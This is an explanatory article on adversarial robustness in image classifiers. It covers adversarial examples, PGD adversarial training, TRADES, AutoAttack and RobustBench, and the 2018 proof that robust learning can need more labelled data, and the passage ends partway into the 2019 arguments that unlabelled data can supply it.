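# How Much Labelled Data Adversarial Robustness Needs, and Whether Unlabelled Data Can Replace It

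## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier learns from labelled examples (pictures paired with their correct class), and a good one gets well over 90% of new pictures right on common benchmarks. The same classifier can get all of them wrong if an adversary alters the pixels by amounts a person would barely notice. Some training methods reduce this weakness, but they seem to need more data than ordinary training, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Researchers have since tried to work out how much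 more, and whether the additional data must be labelled.

### One image, and the size of a small change

The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A neural network called GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a panda as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a faint pattern to the photograph, the network classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The altered picture is the adversarial example, and the pattern is called an adversarial perturbation.

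The pattern looks like noise but is calculated from the network's loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a labelled input. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the loss, and named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

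They explain why such a small perturbation is enough with one line of algebra. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and sums the products, and the weights have average size $m$. Changing each pixel by ε, in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero on the sum, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

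An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the panda perturbation as the size of the smallest bit, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes it as too small for an 8-bit PNG to store. Most later work uses a larger budget of 8/255, which allows each value to move up to eight steps in either direction. A value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range.

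### Threat models and datasets

A threat model is the set of changes that the adversary may make. Researchers usually define it as a ball around the original input $x$, with radius ε:

- the ℓ∞ ball contains every $x'$ in which no single value differs from the original by more than ε;
- the ℓ2 ball contains every $x'$ whose straight-line distance from the original, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$, is at most ε.

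The experiments repeatedly use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (Street View House Numbers). CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It is a hand-labelled subset of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. SVHN has photographs of digits, with about 73,000 for training, 26,000 for testing and an extra 531,000 that are also labelled. Images in both datasets are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image consists of 3,072 numbers.

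*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the adversary change a single colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. Changing every value by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, far over the ℓ2 budget. So a robustness figure is meaningful only when its threat model is stated, and figures for the two budgets are not comparable.

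Croce and colleagues use values of ε small enough that the true class should stay the same everywhere in the ball. They concede that resistance to changes within the ball is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since neither ball captures rotations or colour shifts very well. They assume a "white-box" adversary, one with full knowledge of the model.

### Standard error and robust error

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the classifier assigns to input $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. The standard error is the probability of a mistake on a fresh, unmodified example:

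$$\text{err}_{\text{standard}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x) \neq y\big].$$

The robust error is the probability that a mistake exists somewhere in the ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$:

$$\text{err}_{\text{robust}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : f(x') \neq y\big].$$

An example counts as a robust error if the classifier misclassifies even one point $x'$ in the ball. Standard accuracy is one minus standard error, and robust accuracy is one minus robust error. Because $x$ itself lies in the ball, robust error is never below standard error.

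Robust error can be much higher than standard error. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy problem in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct class alternates between positive and negative in stripes of width ε. A classifier that reproduces the stripes perfectly has a standard error of 0 and a robust error of 100%, because every point lies within ε of the next stripe. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard error of 50%, and its robust error is the same because perturbations can't change its answer. The problem is harsher than image benchmarks are meant to be, because its perturbations move inputs into stripes where the true class is different.

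### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ (the numbers that determine its output) so as to lower the average loss on the training set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an adversary inside that procedure and wrote the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

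$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big].$$

The attack is the inner maximization, which finds the point in the ball where the current network's loss is highest. Training then chooses weights that keep the loss low even at that worst point, which is the outer minimization. Adversarial training alternates between these steps. It perturbs each batch of images to raise the loss under the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels.

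Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Suppose the budget is 8, the step size α is 2, and earlier steps have raised one colour value from 120 in the original image to 127. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss at the current image. If the gradient for this value is positive, the value goes up by 2, to 129. That exceeds the budget by 1, so the projection Π brings it back to 128. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, each in the direction that increases the loss. Finally, the algorithm clips every value to between 0 and 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). For CIFAR-10, Mądry and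 colleagues started from a random point in the ball and took seven such steps for each training image.

FGSM is the one-step version of PGD and uses the whole perturbation budget in that step. It was too weak to train against at this budget. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and were not robust to PGD.

Danskin's theorem only partly justifies the weight update. It guarantees that, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a valid direction for lowering the outer loss. Common networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the case for the method rests on experiments. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, the runs ended at very similar loss values.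 From this they conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% standard accuracy, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues reported that adversarial training is also typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts: the standard error, and a "boundary error" that counts the inputs which the classifier gets right but which lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. In the notation that Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and many others adopted, the loss is

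$$L_{\text{standard}}(\theta, x, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big).$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{p'(c)}$, which is zero when the two lists are equal and grows as they differ more. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on $x$ and 0.6 on the worst $x'$. The standard loss is about 0.11 and the divergence about 0.23. With β set to 6, the second term is about 1.36, most of the total, even though the predicted class has not changed.

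Zhang and colleagues use PGD for the inner maximum here too, but they start it from $x$ plus a little random noise. At $x' = x$ the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and PGD would have no direction to move in.

The number β sets how much weight training gives to robustness relative to standard accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.1, it reached 91.3% standard accuracy and 26.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. It reached 87.0% and 44.7% with β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% with β = 5.

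The correct class $y$ appears only in the first term. The second term compares the network's predictions on $x$ and $x'$, so computing it doesn't require a labelled image. It stands in for the probability that the predicted class changes somewhere in the ball, which later work treats as the stability term of the robust error. Zhang and colleagues noted in passing that extra unlabelled images could therefore give a better estimate of it.

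### Attacks, certificates and the leaderboard

An input counts towards robust error if the model misclassifies any point in the ball around it. Croce and colleagues point out that checking this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers report an upper or lower bound on robust error.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A misclassified $x'$ proves that the classifier fails on that example, but an attack that finds none may have missed one that a better search would find. For example, the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

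A certificate is a proof that the classifier's prediction is correct at every point in the ball, and certified accuracy is the share of test examples for which such a proof succeeds. In randomised smoothing, for example, the classifier predicts by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, and a large enough majority guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a certain ℓ2 distance. A proof can fail even when no adversarial example exists, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, often a loose one. If an attack breaks 4,000 of 10,000 test images and a certificate covers 3,000, the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 60%.

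Because weak attacks had often misled researchers, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed a fixed suite of attacks called AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced many of PGD's failures to its constant step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The loss is a problem because it depends on the scale of the class scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every decision the same, but it pushes the probabilities to nearly 0 or 1, and the gradient rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. Without a gradient to follow, PGD misses adversarial examples that exist, so the network looks more robust than it is.

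AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that halves automatically when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm on a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model.

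Croce and Hein's attack suite has nothing for the user to tune, which removes one common way of making a defence look good. They ran it on more than 50 published models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They presented the suite as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built around that test. It admits only models with generally non-zero gradients, no randomness in their output and no optimisation loop when classifying, because zero gradients, randomness and such loops tend to defeat standard attacks without making a model much more robust. It marks entries that used extra training data, and it records a lower figure whenever a custom attack beats AutoAttack. In late 2020 the leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial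 robustness*, listed an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. It listed TRADES at 53.08% robust accuracy, lower than the 56.61% that Zhang and colleagues had measured with 20-step PGD. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, and that the most accurate robust models are still clearly less accurate than ordinary ones on unmodified images.

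### Labels and sample complexity

In supervised learning, every training example has a label, normally one that a person supplied or checked. Semi-supervised learning combines labelled examples with unlabelled inputs. In self-training, a long-standing semi-supervised method, a first model is trained on the labelled examples and assigns a class (a pseudo-label) to each unlabelled input, and a second model is then trained on all the data. Self-supervised learning computes its training targets from the inputs themselves, without human labels for the task. For example, a program might rotate each picture by a random multiple of 90 degrees and train a network to predict the angle. Labels are usually used afterwards to teach the network the classes that people care about.

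Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learning algorithm needs to reach a given error. The same problem has both a standard and a robust sample complexity, depending on which error is measured. In the semi-supervised setting, labelled and unlabelled examples are counted separately, because unlabelled examples are usually far cheaper to collect.

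## The 2018 proof that robust learning can need more data

### A network that is robust only on its training images

Schmidt and colleagues started from an experiment on two datasets. They trained networks adversarially with PGD and measured robust accuracy on the training and test images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in near black and white, the two figures were close, and robust test accuracy reached about 90%. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network, a common type of large convolutional network, classified every training image correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. No published network had done better on CIFAR-10 at the time. The same network classified about 87% of unmodified test images correctly (the paper mistakenly prints this figure as an error rate).

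The robust generalisation gap is the difference between robust accuracy on the training set and robust accuracy on the test set. A gap of 50 points is unlikely to come from too little network capacity or a failure of optimisation, because adversarial training found weights that made the network robust on the 50,000 training images. That robustness did not carry over to new images, although standard accuracy mostly did. The usual remedy for poor generalisation is more data, so Schmidt and colleagues asked how many examples robust learning needs compared with standard learning. Earlier theory had mostly studied fixed classifiers or unlimited data, where that question doesn't arise.

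### The Gaussian model

Nobody can write down the distribution of natural photographs, so Schmidt and colleagues analysed a much simpler one. An example in their Gaussian model comes about in two steps:

1. Pick a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Draw $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, from a normal distribution with mean $y\theta^\star$ and standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

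The positive class is centred on the vector $\theta^\star$, and the negative class on $-\theta^\star$. (This vector is unrelated to the θ of the previous section, which stood for a network's weights.) The length of $\theta^\star$ is $\sqrt d$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise σ is of order $d^{1/4}$. The learner is given all this except $\theta^\star$ itself.

When $d$ = 1,000,000, the entries of $\theta^\star$ are all +1 or −1, and σ = 30 (a little below $d^{1/4} \approx 31.6$), a guess from one coordinate is right only about 51% of the time, because the two class centres are 2 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 30. Someone who knew $\theta^\star$ could combine all the coordinates into the score $\langle \theta^\star, x\rangle = \sum_i \theta^\star_i x_i$ and answer with its sign. This answer would almost always be right, since the score averages 1,000,000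 for the positive class and −1,000,000 for the negative class, with a standard deviation of only 30,000.

That classifier is also robust. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.25 can lower the score of a positive example by 0.25 per coordinate, or 250,000 in total, and the remaining 750,000 is still 25 standard deviations above zero. So an accurate and robust linear classifier exists, and the only difficulty is learning $\theta^\star$ from examples.

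For standard accuracy, one example is enough. The classifier multiplies the example by its label to get $w = yx$, a noisy copy of $\theta^\star$, and labels new inputs by the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that its standard error is at most 1% with high probability, provided that σ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. On a new positive example the score averages about $d$, and its standard deviation is about $\sigma\|w\|_2 \approx \sigma^2\sqrt d$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the length of $w$. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation is about $\sqrt d/\sigma^2$, which stays the same as $d$ grows if σ grows like $d^{1/4}$, so one example is enough in any number of dimensions. The classifier's accuracy depends on the constant. With a million coordinates, the explicit version of the theorem guarantees 1% error for σ up to about 2.9, while σ = 30 gives an error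 of about 13%.

### The price of robustness for the sample mean

With $n$ examples, the natural classifier uses the average of the noisy copies, $w = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$. Carmon and colleagues, who later used the same model to ask whether the additional examples need labels, give its robust accuracy in closed form. The worst perturbation is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues described for a weighted sum. It lowers the score of a positive example by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w$. The robust accuracy is therefore

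$$\Phi\left(\frac{\langle w, \theta^\star\rangle - \varepsilon \|w\|_1}{\sigma \|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Setting ε to zero gives the standard accuracy.

For the example with a million coordinates, $\langle w, \theta^\star\rangle$ is about 1,000,000 whatever the number of training examples. The other quantities change with $n$, and a particular random sample would shift the accuracies by a point or so at most where they are not close to 0% or 100%:

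| Training examples | Loss of score under attack, $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ | Spread of the score, $\sigma\lVert w\rVert_2$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,990,000 | 900,000 | 87% | 0% |
| 16 | 1,510,000 | 227,000 | about 100% | 1% |
| 36 | 1,020,000 | 153,000 | about 100% | 46% |
| 64 | 774,000 | 116,000 | about 100% | 97% |
| 100 | 631,000 | 95,000 | about 100% | about 100% |

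At 16 examples the classifier makes about five mistakes per million unmodified inputs, but an adversary can defeat it on 99% of inputs. This is because noise in $w$ affects the two terms of the numerator differently. Positive and negative noise mostly cancels in $\langle w, \theta^\star\rangle$, but not in $\|w\|_1$, which sums absolute values. After one example the entries of $w$ have an average absolute size of about 24, nearly all of it noise. The adversary gains 0.25 × 24 = 6 per coordinate, compared with a class signal of 1 per coordinate.

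Averaging over $n$ examples reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each entry to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so its mean absolute value is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The signal and the attack are equal in size when $0.8\,\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n = 1$, which means $n \approx 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or 36 in the example. Since $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt d$, the number of examples needed is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

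Schmidt and colleagues prove this scaling in general. For any ε between $\frac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac14$, on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for the sample mean to have a robust error of at most 1% with high probability. For a smaller ε, one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

The main theorem of Schmidt and colleagues shows that no algorithm can need far fewer examples than the sample mean does. Suppose that each entry of $\theta^\star$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and that the noise σ is of order $d^{1/4}$. If $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, then every learning algorithm, however much computing power it uses, has an expected robust error of at least $\frac12(1 - 1/d)$. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust error of one half, so an algorithm with that few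 examples can learn essentially nothing about robust classification. Robust learning therefore needs between order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ and order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, whereas standard learning needs only one.

The proof looks at the problem from the position of a learner who has seen the sample and has to bet on what new examples will look like. Multiplying each training example by its label gives $z_i = y_i x_i$, so the sample amounts to $n$ noisy copies of $\theta^\star$, with average $\bar z$. By Bayes' rule for normal distributions, what the learner then knows about $\theta^\star$ is again a normal distribution, with mean

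$$\mu' = \frac{n}{\sigma^2 + n}\,\bar z.$$

The average is pulled strongly towards zero when σ² is much larger than $n$, because a few noisy copies are weak evidence about any single entry.

A new positive example is $\theta^\star$ plus fresh noise, so given the sample, it follows a normal distribution centred at $\mu'$. A new negative example follows a normal distribution with the same spread, centred at $-\mu'$. A classifier can tell the classes apart only by the difference between these centres.

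Now suppose the adversary subtracts $\mu'$ from every positive example and adds $\mu'$ to every negative one. Both classes then follow the same distribution, centred at zero. Any classifier the algorithm produces labels a share $a$ of that distribution negative and the remaining $1 - a$ positive, so it misclassifies a share $a$ of the positive examples and $1-a$ of the negative ones. The classes are equally common, so the overall error is $\frac12 a + \frac12(1-a) = \frac12$.

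The adversary may do this only if no entry of $\mu'$ exceeds ε in absolute value. Averaged over all possible samples, $\mu'$ is distributed like $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}\;v$, where the $d$ entries of $v$ are independent standard normal variables. The expected robust error of any algorithm is therefore at least

$$\frac12 \Pr\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}}\;\max_i |v_i| \le \varepsilon\right].$$

With probability at least $1 - 1/d$, the largest of $d$ standard normal variables is below $2\sqrt{2\log d}$. When this holds and $n \le \varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(8\log d)$, the adversary's shift is within the budget. Setting $\sigma^2$ to order $\sqrt d$ then gives the theorem. The logarithm appears because the budget limits every coordinate of the shift, including the largest.

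With a million coordinates, σ = 30 and a single training example, the entries of $\mu'$ have a standard deviation of about 0.033, and the largest is usually about 0.17. This is within the adversary's budget of 0.25, so the adversary can remove all the learner's information about the difference between the classes by changing each coordinate by at most 0.17, against natural noise of 30. With two examples, every algorithm still has an expected robust error of at least 45%. With three, the largest entry usually exceeds 0.25 and the lower bound no longer rules anything out. The sample mean needs several dozen examples in the closely related case of ±1 entries. The upper and lower bounds agree on how the requirement grows with $d$, but they can be far apart for a problem of fixed size.

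The proof gives a stronger result than the theorem's wording suggests, in two ways. First, the adversary's shift depends on the training sample and the class, but not on the classifier or the particular input, so one perturbation per class defeats every algorithm trained on that sample. Similarly, adversarial examples made for one real network often fool another. Second, moving the class centres by $\mu'$ between training and testing has the same effect as perturbing individual inputs, so the bound also covers a form of distribution shift.

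### Binary data and thresholding

The 90% robust accuracy on MNIST is hard to explain with the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues therefore studied another distribution, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1, similar to MNIST, where almost every pixel is black or white. In this Bernoulli model, $\theta^\star$ is a list of $d$ signs. Each coordinate of an example equals $y\theta^\star_i$ with probability $\frac12 + \tau$ and has the opposite sign otherwise.

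The bias τ plays the role that σ played before, and a small τ corresponds to a large σ. If τ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$, one example again gives a standard error of at most 1%. With a million coordinates, τ = 0.039 is enough, so each coordinate needs to match its class only about 54% of the time.

Linear classifiers show the same gap as in the Gaussian model. To withstand the adversary on an example, a linear classifier needs $y\langle w, x\rangle > \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. But the average of $y\langle w, x\rangle$ cannot exceed $2\tau\|w\|_1$, and the average reaches that value only if the signs of $w$ match those of $\theta^\star$. This has two consequences:

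- No linear classifier has a robust error below one sixth once ε exceeds 3τ, however much data it learns from.
- For smaller ε, an algorithm restricted to linear classifiers needs at least order $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$ examples to do noticeably better than chance. Schmidt and colleagues show that a small sample leaves the learner nearly undecided about each individual sign in $\theta^\star$, so that $\langle w, \theta^\star\rangle$ is small compared with $\|w\|_1$ for any $w$ the learner might choose.

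The bound contains $d$ where the Gaussian bound has $\sqrt d$, but here $\varepsilon$ can be at most of order $d^{-1/4}$. At that size, $\varepsilon^2 d$ is of order $\sqrt d$, so the two settings need about the same amount of data.

Adding one non-linear step removes the need for extra data. Before classifying, the model replaces every coordinate that is zero or more with +1 and every negative coordinate with −1. An adversary that can change each coordinate by up to 0.9 can lower a +1 to 0.1, but thresholding restores it to +1. For any ε below 1, this step undoes every perturbation exactly, so the classifier learned from a single example has a robust error of at most 1%.

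The two models are equally easy for standard learning, but robust learning needs more examples in the Gaussian model by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. Standard sample complexity therefore does not predict robust sample complexity. The Bernoulli model also shows that the Gaussian result does not hold for every distribution. Its gap between standard and robust learning comes entirely from using the wrong kind of classifier, whereas no choice of classifier removes the gap in the Gaussian model.

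### Experiments with smaller training sets

To look for the gap in real data, Schmidt and colleagues trained convolutional networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. SVHN was the most useful because its extra images give it by far the largest training set. Each subset had equal numbers from every class and contained all the smaller subsets. The researchers trained with several perturbation budgets, using 20 PGD steps on MNIST and 10 on the other datasets, and tested every network with 20-step PGD. For each subset size and test budget, they kept the best accuracy that any of their settings reached, to measure what the data allowed rather than how well one configuration did. For almost all test budgets, the best robust accuracy came from training with the largest budget they tried.

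They conclude from the resulting curves that, on every dataset, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more examples than reaching the same standard accuracy. They also conclude that on SVHN, where there was enough data for the curves to level off, standard accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did.

The SVHN result is the better evidence because the robust curve kept rising after the standard curve had flattened, which the definitions don't require. Reaching a fixed accuracy later is weaker evidence. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, so the robust curve can reach any given level no earlier than the standard curve, even if the extra difficulty has nothing to do with the amount of data. The size of the effect is less certain, because a 20-step PGD attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and choosing the best setting by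 its test accuracy slightly inflates every point on the curves.

The researchers also tried the thresholding idea on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They replaced a network's first layer with two fixed filters, $\text{ReLU}(x - \varepsilon)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x - (1 - \varepsilon))$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If an adversary raises a pixel from 0 to at most ε, both filters still produce zero, so the change doesn't affect the rest of the network.

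Networks with this layer reached good robust accuracy from significantly fewer examples. At ε = 0.1 the layer gave nearly the best robustness then known on MNIST, without any other change to the architecture or the training algorithm. The original network could have learned such filters by itself, so the new layer added no capacity and in fact took some away. Its benefit came from building in a fact about the data that adversarial training would otherwise have had to extract from examples. (There is some reason for caution about larger test budgets, because the filters have zero gradient wherever their output is flat, and PGD can then overstate robustness.)

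On CIFAR-10 the thresholding layer made no significant difference. This fits the theory, because the colour values of photographs are spread over the whole range and rounding them would destroy information. Researchers in those years had tested several defences mainly on MNIST, but strong results there were weak evidence for a defence, because a fixed layer with no trained weights did almost as well.

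### How far the proof reaches

Schmidt and colleagues defend their simple model on the ground that a lower bound for an easy problem carries over to harder ones, since any richer family of distributions that contains the Gaussian model as a special case is at least as hard. This is correct, but it applies only to algorithms that have to succeed across the whole family. Schmidt and colleagues name two ways in which real images could escape the bound. The noise in real images might be much smaller relative to the differences between classes. Or an algorithm designed with prior knowledge about images might succeed on the particular $\theta^\star$ that corresponds to real images while failing on most others. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it averages over every direction in which $\theta^\star$ could point. Convolutional layers already supply some prior knowledge about images, and the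 thresholding layer on MNIST clearly supplies more.

The regime matters as much as the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues tuned σ so that a single example suffices for standard learning, and this makes the contrast as sharp as possible. Carmon and colleagues restate the model for a standard task that needs $n_0$ examples, with $\sigma = (n_0 d)^{1/4}$. Leaving constants aside, robust learning then needs more examples by a factor of

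$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_0}}.$$

The factor shrinks as standard learning gets harder. For inputs with 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = ¼, it is about 3.5 when $n_0 = 1$ and about 1.1 when $n_0 = 10$. Learning CIFAR-10 to high standard accuracy takes thousands of examples, so the formula, taken literally, gives no gap there. The Gaussian model proves that a gap can exist and explains how it arises, but it can't be used to estimate how many more photographs a robust network needs, and the theorem doesn't quantitatively account for the 50-point generalisation gap observed on CIFAR-10.

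The constants support the same conclusion. With explicit constants, the upper bound is $64\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, assuming that σ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$. For a million coordinates and ε = ¼, the bound is 4,000 examples. But σ must then be below 1, and the closed form above shows that one example already gives a robust classifier. Even with σ at its limit of $d^{1/4}/32$, the sample mean needs more than one example for robustness only when $d$ reaches several hundred million.

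Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, call the 2018 setting "a very specific regime" that is "low-noise by design". They drop most of its assumptions, allowing any distance between the classes, noise that differs between coordinates or is correlated across them, and any set of perturbations that is convex and symmetric about zero, including ℓ2 as well as ℓ∞ balls. They also bound the worst-case error over $\theta^\star$ instead of the average error over a normal prior.

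They measure a problem's difficulty by its signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the class centres in units of the noise. For robust learning, they compute this ratio after the adversary has pushed the centres as close together as the budget permits. Under an ℓ∞ adversary with equal, independent noise, each entry of $\theta^\star$ moves towards zero by ε, stopping if it reaches zero. The best robust classifier uses the shrunken vector as its weights, so it ignores any coordinate that the adversary can reduce to zero.

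Two problems can have the same standard ratio but very different adversarial ratios. Dan and colleagues give an example with unit noise and an ℓ∞ budget of $6/\sqrt d$. In the first problem, every entry of the class centre is $6/\sqrt d$. In the second, one entry is 6 and the rest are zero. The best standard error is about one in a billion in both. In the first problem, the adversary can erase the signal completely, so no classifier can do better than chance against it, even with unlimited data. In the second, the best robust error is still close to one in a billion when $d$ is large.

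For problems where a robust classifier does exist, Dan and colleagues find how quickly learning approaches the best possible robust error. Up to lower-order terms, the excess over that best error is of order

$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac{d}{n},$$

where $r$ is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. With no adversary, $r$ becomes the standard ratio and the same formula describes standard learning. Robust learning costs more because the adversary lowers $r$. If the standard ratio is 6 and the adversarial ratio is 4, for example, the leading term implies about $e^{(36-16)/8} \approx 12$ times as many examples for the same excess error. That factor depends on the two ratios and not on $d$. The $\sqrt d$ in the 2018 theorem comes from a setting where the signal-to-noise ratio itself grows with the dimension, and where the learner has far fewer examples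 than coordinates.

Robust learning can still need many more examples under these weaker assumptions, but the number depends on where the signal lies and how much of it the adversary can remove. Schmidt and colleagues left several questions open, including whether the gap can be larger than $\sqrt d$ and whether some settings force errors on nearly all inputs instead of half. They also asked about fixed classes of classifiers under arbitrary distributions, which requires different tools.

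## The 2019 argument that the extra data need no labels

In May and June 2019, four research groups, including Carmon and colleagues, independently argued that the additional data for robust learning can be unlabelled. A robust classifier is accurate on unmodified inputs, and its predictions stay the same when an adversary perturbs those inputs. Learning to be accurate requires comparatively few labels, and one can check whether a prediction changes without knowing the correct label.

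### Splitting the robust error

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, derive the split for any classifier $f$ and any set of perturbations. Take an input $x$ with correct class $y$ and a point $x'$ in the ball around it. If $f$ is right about $x$ and gives the same answer at $x'$, then it is right about $x'$ too. So a mistake at $x'$ means that $f$ is wrong about $x$, or that its answer changes between $x$ and $x'$, or both. Applying this to the worst point in each ball and averaging over examples gives

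$$\text{err}_{\text{robust}}(f) \;\le\; \text{err}_{\text{standard}}(f) \;+\; \Pr_{x}\big[\exists\, x' \in B_\varepsilon(x) : f(x') \neq f(x)\big].$$

The last probability is the stability term. The correct class $y$ does not appear in it, so a program can estimate it from images alone by attacking each image and recording whether the predicted class changes.

The boundary error in TRADES differs slightly from the stability term because it counts only inputs that the classifier gets right. This restriction makes the split exact, but measuring the boundary error then requires labels. The stability term drops the restriction, so the bound counts inputs that are both misclassified and unstable twice. This loosens the bound only slightly, since the share of such inputs cannot exceed the standard error. The stability term is also a lower bound on the robust error, because if the classifier gives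 two different answers within one ball, at least one of them is wrong.

On CIFAR-10, the stability term is much larger than the other term. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a standard error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under 20 steps of PGD, so instability must account for at least 41.5 points. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) cites this as the reason to use extra data to improve stability.

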